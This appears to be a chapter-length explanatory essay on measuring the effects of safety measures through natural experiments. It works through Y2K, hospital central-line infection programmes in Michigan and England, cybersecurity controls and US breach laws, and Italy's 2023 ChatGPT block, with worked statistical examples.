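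Governments wound up their programmes. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center planned to close the next day. Quiggin complains that Australia's official account of its programme ran to 17 pages and did not attempt to weigh costs against benefits. People have mostly gone on believing what they saw in their own workplace. When Quiggin returned to the subject after 25 years, he agreed that critical systems in large organisations had needed repair, but maintained that the campaign had wasted a lot of other people's time and money. One reader replied that, while working on laboratory software in the late 1990s, he had found faults that would have affected tests for millions of patients in Queensland.

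### Y2K in arguments about AI

The forum essay *Y2K*, subtitled "Successful Practice for AI Alignment", presents the episode as a hopeful precedent for preventing dangerous AI. In its account, experts warned of a disaster, the world coordinated, and the disaster did not come. The essay draws its evidence from the lecture by Thomas, who had led the Y2K business at the consultancy Deloitte. He therefore had an interest in the outcome, although he concedes that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat.

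Other people cite Y2K as a reason to distrust experts. Thomas mentions the use of this argument against warnings about climate change, and The Conversation mentions its use by opponents of vaccination. Anyone who wants to dismiss warnings about AI can use it too. People who argue this way assume that the repairs did nothing, which the comparison between countries does not establish.

Loeb, a historian, believes the danger was real but draws a different lesson from it. In his view, Y2K mattered because societies had come to depend on computers that most people never saw, and because a sensible way of saving memory had become a standard that nobody revisited. He thinks people should worry less about AI ending the world and more about companies building it into banking, telecommunications, and oil and gas.

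The forum essay acknowledges that Y2K was easier to deal with than other threats. It had a fixed date, and unlike a virus or a human attacker, the bug did not adapt to the repairs. Above all, people could change the date on a computer and see what would happen if they did nothing. AI developers can do something similar by switching off a filter in a test and counting the dangerous answers that get through. This shows what the filter blocks, but not how many of those answers anybody would have used to do harm.

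## Hospital infection programmes in Michigan and England

Hospital infections happen every month, unlike the century date change, so a hospital that adopts a safety measure can compare its new infection rate with its old one. Intensive care units in Michigan did this from 2004 and reported a fall so large that England copied their programme. England introduced it to hospitals at different dates, but infections seem to have fallen about as fast in the hospitals still waiting to start as in those that had started.

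Both programmes targeted bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes that end in a large blood vessel near the heart. Doctors use the lines to give drugs and monitor very ill patients, but bacteria can get into the blood through them. In the United States these infections may have killed up to 28,000 intensive care patients a year. Hospitals adjust for exposure by counting infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where a catheter-day is one patient with a line in place for one day.

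### The fall in Michigan

The Michigan programme, called Keystone, promoted five practices that American health authorities already recommended. Staff were to wash their hands, use full sterile coverings when inserting a line, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin, and remove lines that patients no longer needed. Units kept the supplies together on a cart and used a checklist. Staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies, and received regular figures on infections in their units.

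*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported data from 103 units over 375,757 catheter-days. The mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days before the programme to 1.4 between 16 and 18 months after it. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The initial mean was much higher than the median because a few units had very high rates. After statistical adjustment for hospital size and teaching status, the estimated reduction was 66 percent, less than the 82 percent fall in the raw mean.

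Of the 103 units, 48 had no figures from before the programme, mostly because they had started it immediately. This could have distorted the result, so Pronovost and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 53 units that had reported throughout. The estimated reduction was larger, at 85 percent.

The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. The participating units had 85 percent of Michigan's intensive care beds, and the study collected no infection rates from the other units. Pronovost and colleagues acknowledged that this made it harder to show cause and effect. They argued that the programme was probably responsible because units had started at different times of year, rates kept falling the longer a unit took part, and there had been no similarly large falls outside Michigan.

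The continuing fall is weak evidence for the programme, because a general decline in infections would produce it too. The model measured time from each unit's own start and did not adjust for the calendar date, so a steady fall across all American hospitals would have made the programme appear to work better and better. Such a trend did exist to some extent. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis of 20 years of data in which rates fell sharply from 1990 onward.

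Michigan's units started at different times, so a month-by-month comparison of units that had begun with those that had not could have helped to separate the programme's effect from the trend. Forty units began between March and May 2004, 35 that summer, 17 in the autumn and 11 later. But the teams chose their own dates, so the keenest may have gone first. Waiting hospitals had also begun to change. In April 2004 the organisers wrote to chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine before their units started. Only 13 of the 67 hospitals had included it in their central-line kits when the project began, and six weeks after the letter 43 had it on their central-line carts.

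Later studies used comparison groups, from which Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that the Michigan effect was probably real. One found that deaths in hospital fell in 95 Keystone hospitals relative to 364 others in the surrounding region, although deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more. In another, researchers chose at random which hospitals outside Michigan would get the programme first, and infections in those hospitals fell faster than the general trend. These results support giving the programme some credit, but do not show that it caused the whole fall in the infection rate from 7.7 to 1.4.

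### Bringing hospitals in one group at a time

In a phased introduction, which statisticians call a stepped design, groups of hospitals start a measure on different dates until all of them have it. Researchers compare the groups that have started with those still waiting, so they can apply difference-in differences repeatedly. Hospitals accept this more readily than a permanent comparison group because every hospital eventually gets the measure. An AI developer could do the same by switching on a filter for one group of customers at a time.

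Suppose three groups of hospitals join a programme six months apart. The first group has 4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days when it joins and 2 a year later. That fall could come from the programme, a general trend, or both. The other groups' infection rates when they join show which.

| Cause of the fall | First group's rate on joining | Second group's rate on joining, after 6 months | Third group's rate on joining, after 12 months |
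|---|---|---|---|
| Programme only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Programme and trend equally | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Trend only | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The first group's infection rates are the same in all three rows, so a before-and-after study of that group alone would credit the programme with preventing 2 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, even in the last row, where the correct figure is zero.

This reasoning requires that the groups started with similar infection rates, or at least that their rates were recorded while they waited. It also assumes that the waiting groups have not already adopted the measure informally, and that everyone counts infections in the same way. Choosing the order at random makes large differences between the groups unlikely if there are enough hospitals. The comparison ends when the last group joins, so it cannot show effects that take longer than the wait to appear.

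### What the waiting hospitals showed

England's programme, Matching Michigan, ran from April 2009 to March 2011 under a government body, the National Patient Safety Agency. Almost every intensive care unit in the country took part, and 196 adult units and 19 children's units sent in data. Units joined in four groups. The first came from the north-east, the next two covered the south and the rest of the north, and the fourth consisted of units that had been unable to join earlier. Each group had a training day on counting infections and, some months later, another on preventing them.

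The adult rate in England fell 60 percent, from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first quarter to 1.48 in the last, which was close to Michigan's 1.4. In a before-and-after study, the programme would have counted as a success. But the 3.7 came from only the 15 adult units in the first group, while the 1.48 came from all four groups.

Each later group joined with a rate close to the one the previous group had reached after training, as in the last row of the invented table. The rate also did not fall faster after the training day on prevention, though it should have if that training had added much to the trend.

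The programme did not target infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care, but these fell at about the same rate as the others, remaining about a fifth of all infections reported. Something seems to have been reducing infections, or at least recorded infections, throughout the hospitals.

The evidence about waiting hospitals is somewhat indirect, because England had no national count of central-line infections before the programme and units began reporting only after their first training day. Researchers therefore knew each group's infection rate when it joined, but not how that rate had changed during most of the wait. Hospitals in the south might always have had fewer infections than those in the north-east. This could explain their low rate on joining, but not why training failed to speed up the fall.

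By the second training day, units had already spent months counting their infections, which may itself have made staff more careful. Comparing the months before and after that day therefore shows what the later training added, but not any benefit from counting.

Many causes of the general trend in England are known. The Department of Health had promoted almost the same practices as Keystone since 2007, and other campaigns followed. Bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, had fallen by half since 2008. Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 intensive care units, including two that had not joined the programme, and found that staff in all of them knew and widely used the recommended practices. One consultant said that wearing a hat was basically the only thing the programme added. In another unit, somebody had crossed out the title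 on the programme's file and written "Exceeding Michigan".

Staff in 11 of the 17 participating units attributed little of what they did to the programme. Five units had used it to reinforce improvements already under way. The programme transformed one unit, where staff were shocked to discover how many infections the unit had, changed their routines under a determined consultant, and brought the rate down to zero. The programme could evidently work in a unit that had a problem and whose staff wanted to solve it, but a few such successes may not show up in an average over nearly 200 units. The observers visited each unit for a limited time, and staff may not know exactly why their habits changed.

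### One definition, many ways of counting

All the English units received the same written definitions but counted different things. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) found that units differed in which patients they included, when they sent blood to the laboratory and how they compiled the results. The researchers saw little sign of cheating, and most of the differences came from ordinary working habits.

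Some of the variation came from the definitions (Dixon-Woods, 2013, *What counts?*). A strict definition required the same microbe to grow in two blood samples, one from the line and one from elsewhere in the body, but many laboratories could not do the necessary tests. A looser definition required only one positive sample and a doctor's judgement that the line was the source. Units used the looser one for two-thirds of the infections they reported. In Michigan, infection-control staff from outside the unit had supplied the counts, whereas in England the unit's own doctors usually decided what counted as an infection from the line.

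Units also differed in which catheter-days they counted. Some left out patients who had a catheter for only a few hours after heart surgery, because their risk was low. This raises a unit's recorded infection rate, since it removes many safe days and few infections. Others left out unusual patients, such as those with several catheters after complex surgery, which probably lowers the rate.

An outside check of 17 units found that they took between 4.8 and 39.6 blood samples per 100 patient-days. The reviewers agreed with the unit's own verdict for 167 of 177 patients whose blood had tested positive, but this is only weak reassurance because most of those patients clearly had no line infection. The units had counted 17 line infections, and the reviewers would have counted 21. Neither the units nor the reviewers could count infections in patients whose blood had not been tested.

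Differences like these affect some comparisons more than others. For example, the true infection rate in each of two hypothetical units might fall from 4 to 2, while Unit A detects 90 percent of its infections and Unit B only 50 percent.

| | Recorded before | Recorded after | Fall | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |
| Unit B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |

A league table would rank B as much safer, although the two are equally safe. The percentage falls are correct because each unit counts infections the same way before and after. But if only A had adopted a measure, subtracting B's absolute fall from A's would wrongly credit the measure with preventing 0.8 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. The percentages would also be wrong if a unit's way of counting changed. If A took fewer samples in the second period and found only 60 percent of its infections,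 its recorded rate would fall to 1.2, a drop of 67 percent.

Dixon-Woods concluded that hospitals' rates were probably unsuitable for league tables or financial penalties unless the hospitals collected data in the same way. The Health Foundation, the charity that funded the research, gave policy makers a similar warning in *Lining Up* (2013).

Chopra and Shojania, in *Recipes for checklists and bundles*, suspect that changes in counting explain part of the English fall. Doctors who have taken precautions against an infection are less likely to suspect one, so they may order fewer blood tests and find fewer infections without any dishonesty. This would also explain why infections from outside intensive care fell in parallel. Fewer tests alone are unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the share of infections that units detected would have had to drop to 40 percent of its starting level.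 But the outside check covered only three months in each unit, so it cannot show whether testing declined.

### Did the programme add little, or did its ideas arrive early?

On one reading, Matching Michigan added little because earlier campaigns were already lowering infection rates, which would have fallen about as far without the programme. Improvement did not speed up after training, which supports this reading, as do the accounts of staff in most of the units that Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited.

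The other reading is that the programme's ideas reached hospitals before they joined it. Its materials were on a public website from the beginning, and Keystone was already famous. Waiting units may also have tried harder because they knew they would soon have to report their infections. Dixon-Woods and colleagues accept that the waiting groups were not true controls, so the evaluation may have underestimated the programme's effect. The same kind of spillover occurred when foreign companies repaired Italian systems before 2000.

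The practices themselves could be effective under either reading. Chopra and Shojania point to studies in which chlorhexidine and full sterile drapes alone reduced infections about as much as the whole Michigan package. If most English hospitals had adopted these simple steps, infections could have fallen everywhere without much change in teamwork or culture. The practices would then explain the fall, and the dispute would be about who had persuaded hospitals to use them.

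The waiting hospitals' records could have settled much of this if they had started long enough before the government announced the programme in 2008. Monthly figures from before and after the announcement would have shown whether the fall had already begun and whether it then steepened.

| Explanation | Infections in waiting hospitals | Practices in waiting hospitals | Blood tests per patient-day |
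|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier campaigns caused the fall | Already falling before the announcement, with no later change of pace | Improved steadily from 2007 or earlier | Steady |
| The programme's ideas spread early | Fell faster after the announcement | Changed once the programme's materials were public | Steady |
| Doctors tested less | Fell on paper only | No change needed | Falling |

The programme did not collect the figures in the last two columns. It did not ask units to report how closely they followed the practices, because it could not check their answers. Observers could have recorded how closely a sample of units followed them before and after each group joined. Even then, a hospital might have copied Keystone directly after reading about it in 2006, in which case Michigan would deserve credit but the English programme would not. Asking each unit when it changed a practice and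 where it got the idea would help to separate the effects of the two programmes.

Comparing English hospitals with those in Scotland and Wales, which the English programme could not easily reach, would also help. Both countries had their own systems for counting central-line infections. If rates there had fallen at the same pace without a similar programme, the case for a general trend would be stronger. The researchers would first have to check that all three countries counted infections in the same way.

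England later built a national system that leaves less to local judgement. Units now submit every positive blood test without deciding whether it meets the definition of a bloodstream infection, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Quality and methodology information*. The system then applies standard definitions to the data. Doctors still decide whose blood to test, so a unit that tests less can appear safer than it is.

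## Security controls across companies and breach laws across US states

Unlike bacteria in a hospital, criminals who break into computers look for weak or valuable targets and change their methods when a defence stops them. People who misuse AI systems are more like these criminals. AI developers, like other companies, can also keep many incidents secret unless a law requires them to report them. Studies of computer security therefore face most of the same difficulties as a comparison of AI developers would.

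A typical study asks which security controls each company has and whether it has had an incident. Controls are protective practices or products, such as encrypting data or promptly installing updates that fix software flaws. If controls work, companies with more of them should have fewer incidents, but some studies find the opposite. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, reviewed this research and showed how simple statistics can link higher security spending, or more updating, with more break-ins. They found that security does matter when a study accounts for how hard attackers are trying and how much of a company they can reach.

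Differences in raw incident counts between companies mostly reflect company size. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) compared 18 studies, eleven of them from industry. In one study, the number of addresses and websites that a web-hosting company managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent.

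### Companies that expect attacks buy protection

Financial firms have some of the best controls and still suffer many incidents, which Woods and Seymour attribute to attackers targeting them more. This kind of selection can reverse the result of a comparison. In an invented example, attackers concentrate on 100 companies and mostly ignore another 100. A control halves any company's risk of an incident, but 80 of the heavily attacked companies buy it and only 20 of the others do.

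| | With the control | Without the control |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily attacked companies | 24 incidents at 80 companies (30%) | 12 incidents at 20 companies (60%) |
| Mostly ignored companies | 1 incident at 20 companies (5%) | 8 incidents at 80 companies (10%) |
| All companies | 25 incidents at 100 companies (25%) | 20 incidents at 100 companies (20%) |

The control works equally well for companies that attackers prefer and for other companies, yet the companies that have it suffer more incidents overall. A researcher could avoid being misled by comparing companies within each group, but would have to know which companies attackers prefer. Usually the researcher can only guess this from features such as size and industry.

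Timing can produce the same misleading pattern even if attackers are equally likely to target every company. A company that suffers a break-in in March may buy a control in April, and a survey in December will then record both. Difference-in-differences does not remove this problem, because the company bought the control in response to a spike in incidents.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to avoid both problems by using an official survey of Israeli companies in 2020 and 2021. The law required companies to answer, and 81 percent did. The analysis covered 993 companies that knew of the government's security guidance, and 46 percent of them had dealt with an incident in the previous 12 months. The survey asked about 20 precautions, from which Gandal and colleagues picked out six basic ones: strong passwords,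 up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption.

After adjustment for size, industry and internet use, companies with all six security controls were 9.5 percentage points more likely to report an incident than other companies, with a standard error of 3.4 points.

The researchers then used instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that leads companies to adopt protection for reasons unrelated to their risk, and it uses only the differences in protection that come from that factor. The factor they chose was whether a company had fully implemented the June 2017 government guidance, which they took as a sign of vigilance. A vigilant company had probably bought its protection early, and not in response to a recent attack.

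After adjustment, companies that had implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six precautions. Their incident rate was about 5.8 points lower. If the precautions explain the whole difference, having all six must reduce the risk by 5.8 ÷ 0.154, or about 38 points. For the most exposed companies, large ones that sold online and used cloud services, the estimated risk fell from 80 percent to 42 percent.

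The sign of the result has changed, but its size is very uncertain. The standard error is 22 points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The calculation also assumes that vigilance reduces incidents only through the six precautions. That is doubtful, because the guidance ran to more than 140 pages and a vigilant company probably protected itself in many other ways, whose effects the calculation attributes to the six precautions. Gandal and colleagues note that some companies may have implemented the guidance because of an attack, which would instead make the estimate too small.

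### Companies that look harder find more

The Israeli survey counted both attempted and successful attacks if the company had to deal with them. A company with poor monitoring may not notice an attempt, so *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), an earlier version of the study, suggests that precautions are probably more effective than the survey implies.

Suppose a company has 100 intrusions in a year, and detects and records 40 of them. It then buys a security system. The number the company records the next year depends on how many intrusions the system blocks and how many of the others it detects.

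| | True intrusions | Share detected | Recorded intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| System blocks half, detection unchanged | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| System blocks half and doubles detection | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| System only doubles detection | 100 | 80% | 80 |

In the third row, the system has halved the number of intrusions, but a before-and-after comparison shows no effect. Subtracting the change at a company without the system would not help, because if that company's record also stayed the same, the estimated effect would still be zero.

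Dividing each count by the share detected gives the true number, so 40 ÷ 0.4 is 100 and 40 ÷ 0.8 is 50. A company can do this only if it knows what share it detects. It might estimate that by staging attacks on itself and counting how many its staff notice. In the English hospitals, the suspected error was too few blood tests, which would have made the programme look better than it was. Security products often include monitoring that detects more attacks, so they tend to look worse than they are.

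Selection and detection effort can together explain why well-protected companies report more incidents, but protection may sometimes attract attacks. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) cites research by Li and colleagues, who found that security investment was associated with fewer breaches at less digitalised organisations and more at highly digitalised ones. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to skilled hackers, who treat the spending as a sign that there is something worth stealing. If they are right, part of the increase in reported incidents is a real increase in breaches.

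### What insurance claims add

A company files an insurance claim because it has lost money. Even a company with poor monitoring will notice a ransom demand, a halted factory or a lawsuit, so claims depend much less on detection effort than a company's own log does. If one intrusion in ten led to a claim, the improvement at the company in the third row of the table would show up as a drop from 10 claims to 5.

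Insurance claims data do not solve the selection problem. Woods and Seymour report a study by the broker Marsh, which asked customers about eleven controls and compared their answers with their claims. Companies that "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off services they did not need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, ranked last of the eleven, with companies that used it 1.44 times less likely to make a claim. Yet Microsoft had found that it reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99 percent.

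Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply multi-factor authentication unevenly, or that Marsh's large customers face attackers who know how to get around it. They also mention a sign of confounding in another study, which covered companies hit by ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays). Of the victims with multi-factor authentication, 69 percent paid, compared with 81 percent of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does nothing obvious to help a company restore its files, so the companies that used it were probably better run in general. Marsh tested one control at a time, so its figure for hardening may also partly reflect good management.

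Claims are also rare. The insurer At-Bay found that 0.14 percent of companies using Microsoft's cloud email filed claims, compared with 0.07 percent of those using Google's. With 10,000 companies on each service, those rates would mean 14 claims and 7 claims. If the two services were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 19 percent of the time. Many industry reports do not state how many companies they covered.

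Claims are also not independent. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) examined claims from 2020 to 2024 and traced more than 5,000 of them to just over 150 shared events, such as the attack on the American payment processor Change Healthcare. When a supplier fails, dozens of its customers may file claims at once, regardless of their own controls. A study that treats these as 5,000 separate tests of the customers' security will greatly overstate its precision.

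The data exclude companies without insurance, including any that insurers refused because their security was poor. They also exclude losses too small to claim for, incidents that the insurer helped resolve before a formal claim, and thefts of information that nobody noticed. Harm to other people appears only if it costs the insured company money. This gap would matter a great deal for AI misuse, since the victim of a fraud may never learn which AI system the offender used.

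*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) draws on cyber insurance to plan insurance for AI agents. The most successful quarter of cyber insurers have consistently spent a share of their premiums on claims that is more than 20 percent lower than that of the market as a whole, and 29 percent lower on average over eight years. The paper attributes this partly to the controls these insurers require and the advice they give, and partly to careful choice of customers. But an insurer that turns away risky companies will pay fewer claims without making anybody safer, and the payout figures do not separate this effect from prevention. The paper acknowledges that most scholars doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm, partly because insurance can encourage crime.

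### States that passed breach laws at different times

Breach-notification laws let researchers compare the effects of a measure that companies had not chosen for themselves. These laws require an organisation that loses personal data to tell the people affected. Legislators hoped that people who were notified would protect themselves against identity theft, for instance by closing an account, and that companies would improve their security to avoid having to notify anyone. California's law took effect in 2003. Eight states followed in 2005, 19 in 2006 and 17 over the next three years, which left five states without a law at the end of 2009.

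Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used these dates to estimate the laws' effect. They obtained the number of identity-theft complaints that people in each state had made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, for every half-year from 2002 to 2009. Fifty states and 16 periods gave 800 observations. Leaving out the adjustments for income, unemployment, other fraud and related laws, their model was

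log(complaints) = state effect + period effect + β × law + noise,

where "law" is 1 if the state had a breach law in force and 0 otherwise. This is difference-in-differences with many starting dates, and β is the change that went with having a law.

The published estimate was a 6.1 percent reduction. The estimate in a working-paper version was 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. The result depended on the scale, as in the example of the two chatbots. When the researchers used complaints per 100,000 people instead of logarithms, the estimated reduction was 4.1 percent and the interval just included zero.

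The result also depended on the years covered. Romanosky (2011), in *Evaluating Data Breach Disclosure Laws*, recalls that his initial analysis of data up to 2006 found no significant effect, and that he publicly said there was no evidence the laws worked. Most of the laws were less than two years old at the time. With three more years of data, companies and consumers had had longer to respond, and a small effect was easier to distinguish from noise. A researcher who had stopped in 2006 could easily have concluded that the laws had no effect, when there was too little data to detect one.

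Selection seems a smaller problem among states than among companies. States with more identity theft did not pass laws noticeably earlier or faster, and the time from a bill's introduction to its taking effect varied from about 2 to 30 months, partly because of legislative calendars. But these checks mainly concern the level of theft, which the method cancels out anyway, rather than sudden rises just before a law.

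### Complaints as a measure of theft

Romanosky and colleagues used identity theft complaints to the FTC as their outcome instead of the number of breaches. Many breaches became public only once a law forced companies to disclose them, so the recorded number rose after the laws passed. Complaints depend on victims noticing the theft and reporting it, however, and publicity about a new law might prompt more of them to report, which would hide part of any benefit. The researchers tried to adjust for this by counting mentions of identity theft in two newspapers in each state, and the estimate held up.

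The complaints also cover all identity theft, including theft that begins with a stolen wallet. The published abstract describes the 6.1 percent as a reduction in identity theft caused by data breaches, but the model measured the change in all complaints. If breaches caused 35 percent of thefts, the highest share in the abstract, the laws would have had to prevent about 17 percent of breach-related thefts to reduce the total by 6.1 percent. If breaches caused 20 percent, Romanosky's own rough estimate, the laws would have had to prevent about 30 percent.

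The estimated reduction in identity theft seems large for notices that many people ignored. In one survey, 44 percent of identity-theft victims had ignored breach notices. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. Better security at companies could have prevented more thefts, but when a national company improves its security, it also protects customers in states without a law, and a comparison between states would miss that benefit. The estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that the laws helped, but a poor measure of how much.

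### Later studies of the laws

By 2018 every state had a breach law, so no state without one was left for comparison. But states kept amending their laws, and *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) used the differences between provisions. For each state that adopted a provision, it compared the rate of identity-theft reports to the FTC with the rate in a synthetic control built from other states. The basic duty to notify consumers reduced reports by about 3 to 5 percent. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced them by about 10 percent.

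Theft reports rose by about 5 percent where companies had to disclose even breaches they considered low-risk. Kesari calls such rules counterproductive, but part of the rise may have come from people who checked their accounts after receiving the extra letters and reported thefts they would otherwise have missed. Kesari also warns of spillover, since a regulator's investigation in one state may protect consumers in another.

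Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied breaches instead of identity theft and found no systematic evidence that the laws had reduced them. Romanosky and colleagues had avoided using breaches as their outcome. If a law halved the number of breaches and doubled the share that became public, the recorded number would not change.

The laws are supposed to work partly by making companies afraid of losing customers. Hydari and colleagues tested this using the theft of 56 million card numbers from the home improvement chain Home Depot, which became news in September 2014. They could not use its rival Lowe's as a comparison group, because customers who left Home Depot would probably go there. Instead, they compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, reasoning that customers could more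 easily leave the first group.

Over 20 weeks, they found no sign that stores near a Lowe's had lost sales or visits relative to the others. The estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a relative loss of 10 percent, but the estimate for visits makes a loss of much more than 5 percent unlikely. Fear of losing customers may therefore do little to improve security, though a company could still fear lawsuits and regulators.

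Breach laws can reduce identity theft only if breaches cause a fair amount of it. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) compared victims' reports before and after 19 very large breaches, or clusters of breaches close together in time. Reports of identity theft rose temporarily afterwards but did not rise significantly around placebo dates, when no such breach had occurred, so a national trend is an unlikely explanation. However, some of the rise may come from people discovering older thefts because news of a huge breach led them to check.

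## Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

American states took 15 years to pass their breach laws, but Italians lost access to ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, almost overnight. The block lasted four weeks in the spring of 2023, while people in neighbouring countries kept using ChatGPT. Economists used this difference to study programmers' output. They did not measure whether the block served its purpose of protecting privacy and keeping children safe.

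### What the regulator ordered

On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some paying subscribers' names, email addresses and partial credit card details. OpenAI fixed the fault the same day and wrote to everyone it might have affected. They included 440 people in Italy, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority.

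The Garante had started investigating after press reports of the leak, but its concerns went well beyond the leak. OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, and seemed to have no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes got facts about people wrong. It was meant for people over 13 but had no age check, so children could receive unsuitable answers. On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company responded by blocking access from Italy, according to the legal news service IRIS Merlin.

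In the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by the end of April. Two others, a plan for verifying ages and a public information campaign, had later deadlines. Access returned on 28 April, as the Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reported. These were the main changes:

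| Subject | What OpenAI changed | Who got the change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A notice explaining how training uses personal data, including data about people who have never used ChatGPT | Europeans, and in some cases people elsewhere |
| Objection | A form for refusing the use of one's data in training | Europeans |
| False statements | Deletion on request, while OpenAI kept looking for a way to correct errors | Europeans |
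| Age | New users had to give a date of birth; those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm a parent's consent | Italians at least |

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because OpenAI had by then set up a recognised office in Ireland, so the case belonged to the Irish authority. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

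### Why economists studied it

Comparing people who use a new tool with people who don't can be misleading, because the users may be keener or more skilled. But the block cut off ChatGPT for everyone in Italy at once, for reasons unrelated to Italian programmers' performance. Programmers in France and Austria worked under the same European privacy law and kept their access. This made the block a natural experiment. Economists could estimate its effect by difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere, provided that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the block.

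They also had good data, because many programmers store their work on GitHub, a website that publicly records each change to an open project and when it was made. Three studies used these records.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* | Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code* |
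|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the block behind the main result | First 2 working days | First 4 working days | All 4 weeks |
| Outcome | Chance of publishing a finished version of a program that day | Chance of producing any output that day | Number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes that week |
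| Overall result | Down about 50%, only among users who named an employer or other organisation | No clear change | Down 6.4% |
| Users with newer accounts | No clear change | Up about 8% | Down 15.2% |

The 50 percent fall is the most striking figure but also the least reliable. On an average day, 2.4 percent of the users who named an organisation published a finished version, and the block lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The standard error was 0.5 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear effect, and the fall had disappeared by the third working day. The 2024 paper, which replaced the one that reported this fall, counted finished versions as only one of several kinds of output.

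In that later paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that newer users did better without ChatGPT because they had been losing time to its mistakes. Their strongest evidence is that project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. The measure rose by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.6 percent.

One of their checks casts some doubt on this. They pretended the block had begun a week earlier, when there should have been no effect, and found that the same measure had fallen by 0.6 points among newer Italian users. That estimate was only marginally significant, but if the week before the real block was unusually poor for these users, part of the later rise may have been a return to normal.

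Bonabi and colleagues matched Italian users with similar ones in France and Portugal. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in output runs from about 2 to 10 percent. They argue that four days was too short to show the effects of losing ChatGPT. But in their weekly figures, Italian output was already 7.9 percent lower in the first week, which included the same four working days, so the short study period cannot fully explain the disagreement. The choice of comparison countries, the matching and the statistical models may all have contributed.

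Reviewing and discussing other people's code did not clearly change during the block, but was 9.6 percent higher after it than before. Bonabi and colleagues count this increase as a benefit of access to ChatGPT, but the result is hard to interpret because, if access raised this activity, losing access should have lowered it.

These estimates are a poor guide to what programmers would lose in a similar block today. ChatGPT's free version then ran on GPT-3.5 and its paid version on GPT-4, and much stronger systems have since replaced both.

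### Synthetic control and the ways round the block

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians had got around the block. People can do this with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server elsewhere, so that someone in Italy can appear to be in France. They can also use Tor, a free network that hides users' locations by passing their traffic through several volunteers' computers.

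For this, they used synthetic control, which builds an artificial Italy out of several countries instead of looking for one that resembles it. In an invented example, the figures are daily users of a privacy tool, in thousands.

| | Country A | Country B | Half A, half B | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Day 2 | 50 | 82 | 66 | 66 |
| Day 3 | 45 | 81 | 63 | 63 |
| Day 4, after the block | 48 | 84 | 66 | 73 |

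The researcher first chooses countries that the block did not affect, A and B, then finds weights that make their average follow Italy's figures before the block. Neither country alone resembles Italy, but an equal mix of the two matches it exactly on all three days. The researcher then uses the same weights to calculate the average after the block. This gives 66, the estimate of what Italy's figure would have been without the block. Italy's actual figure was 73, so the estimated effect is 7, or about 11 percent.

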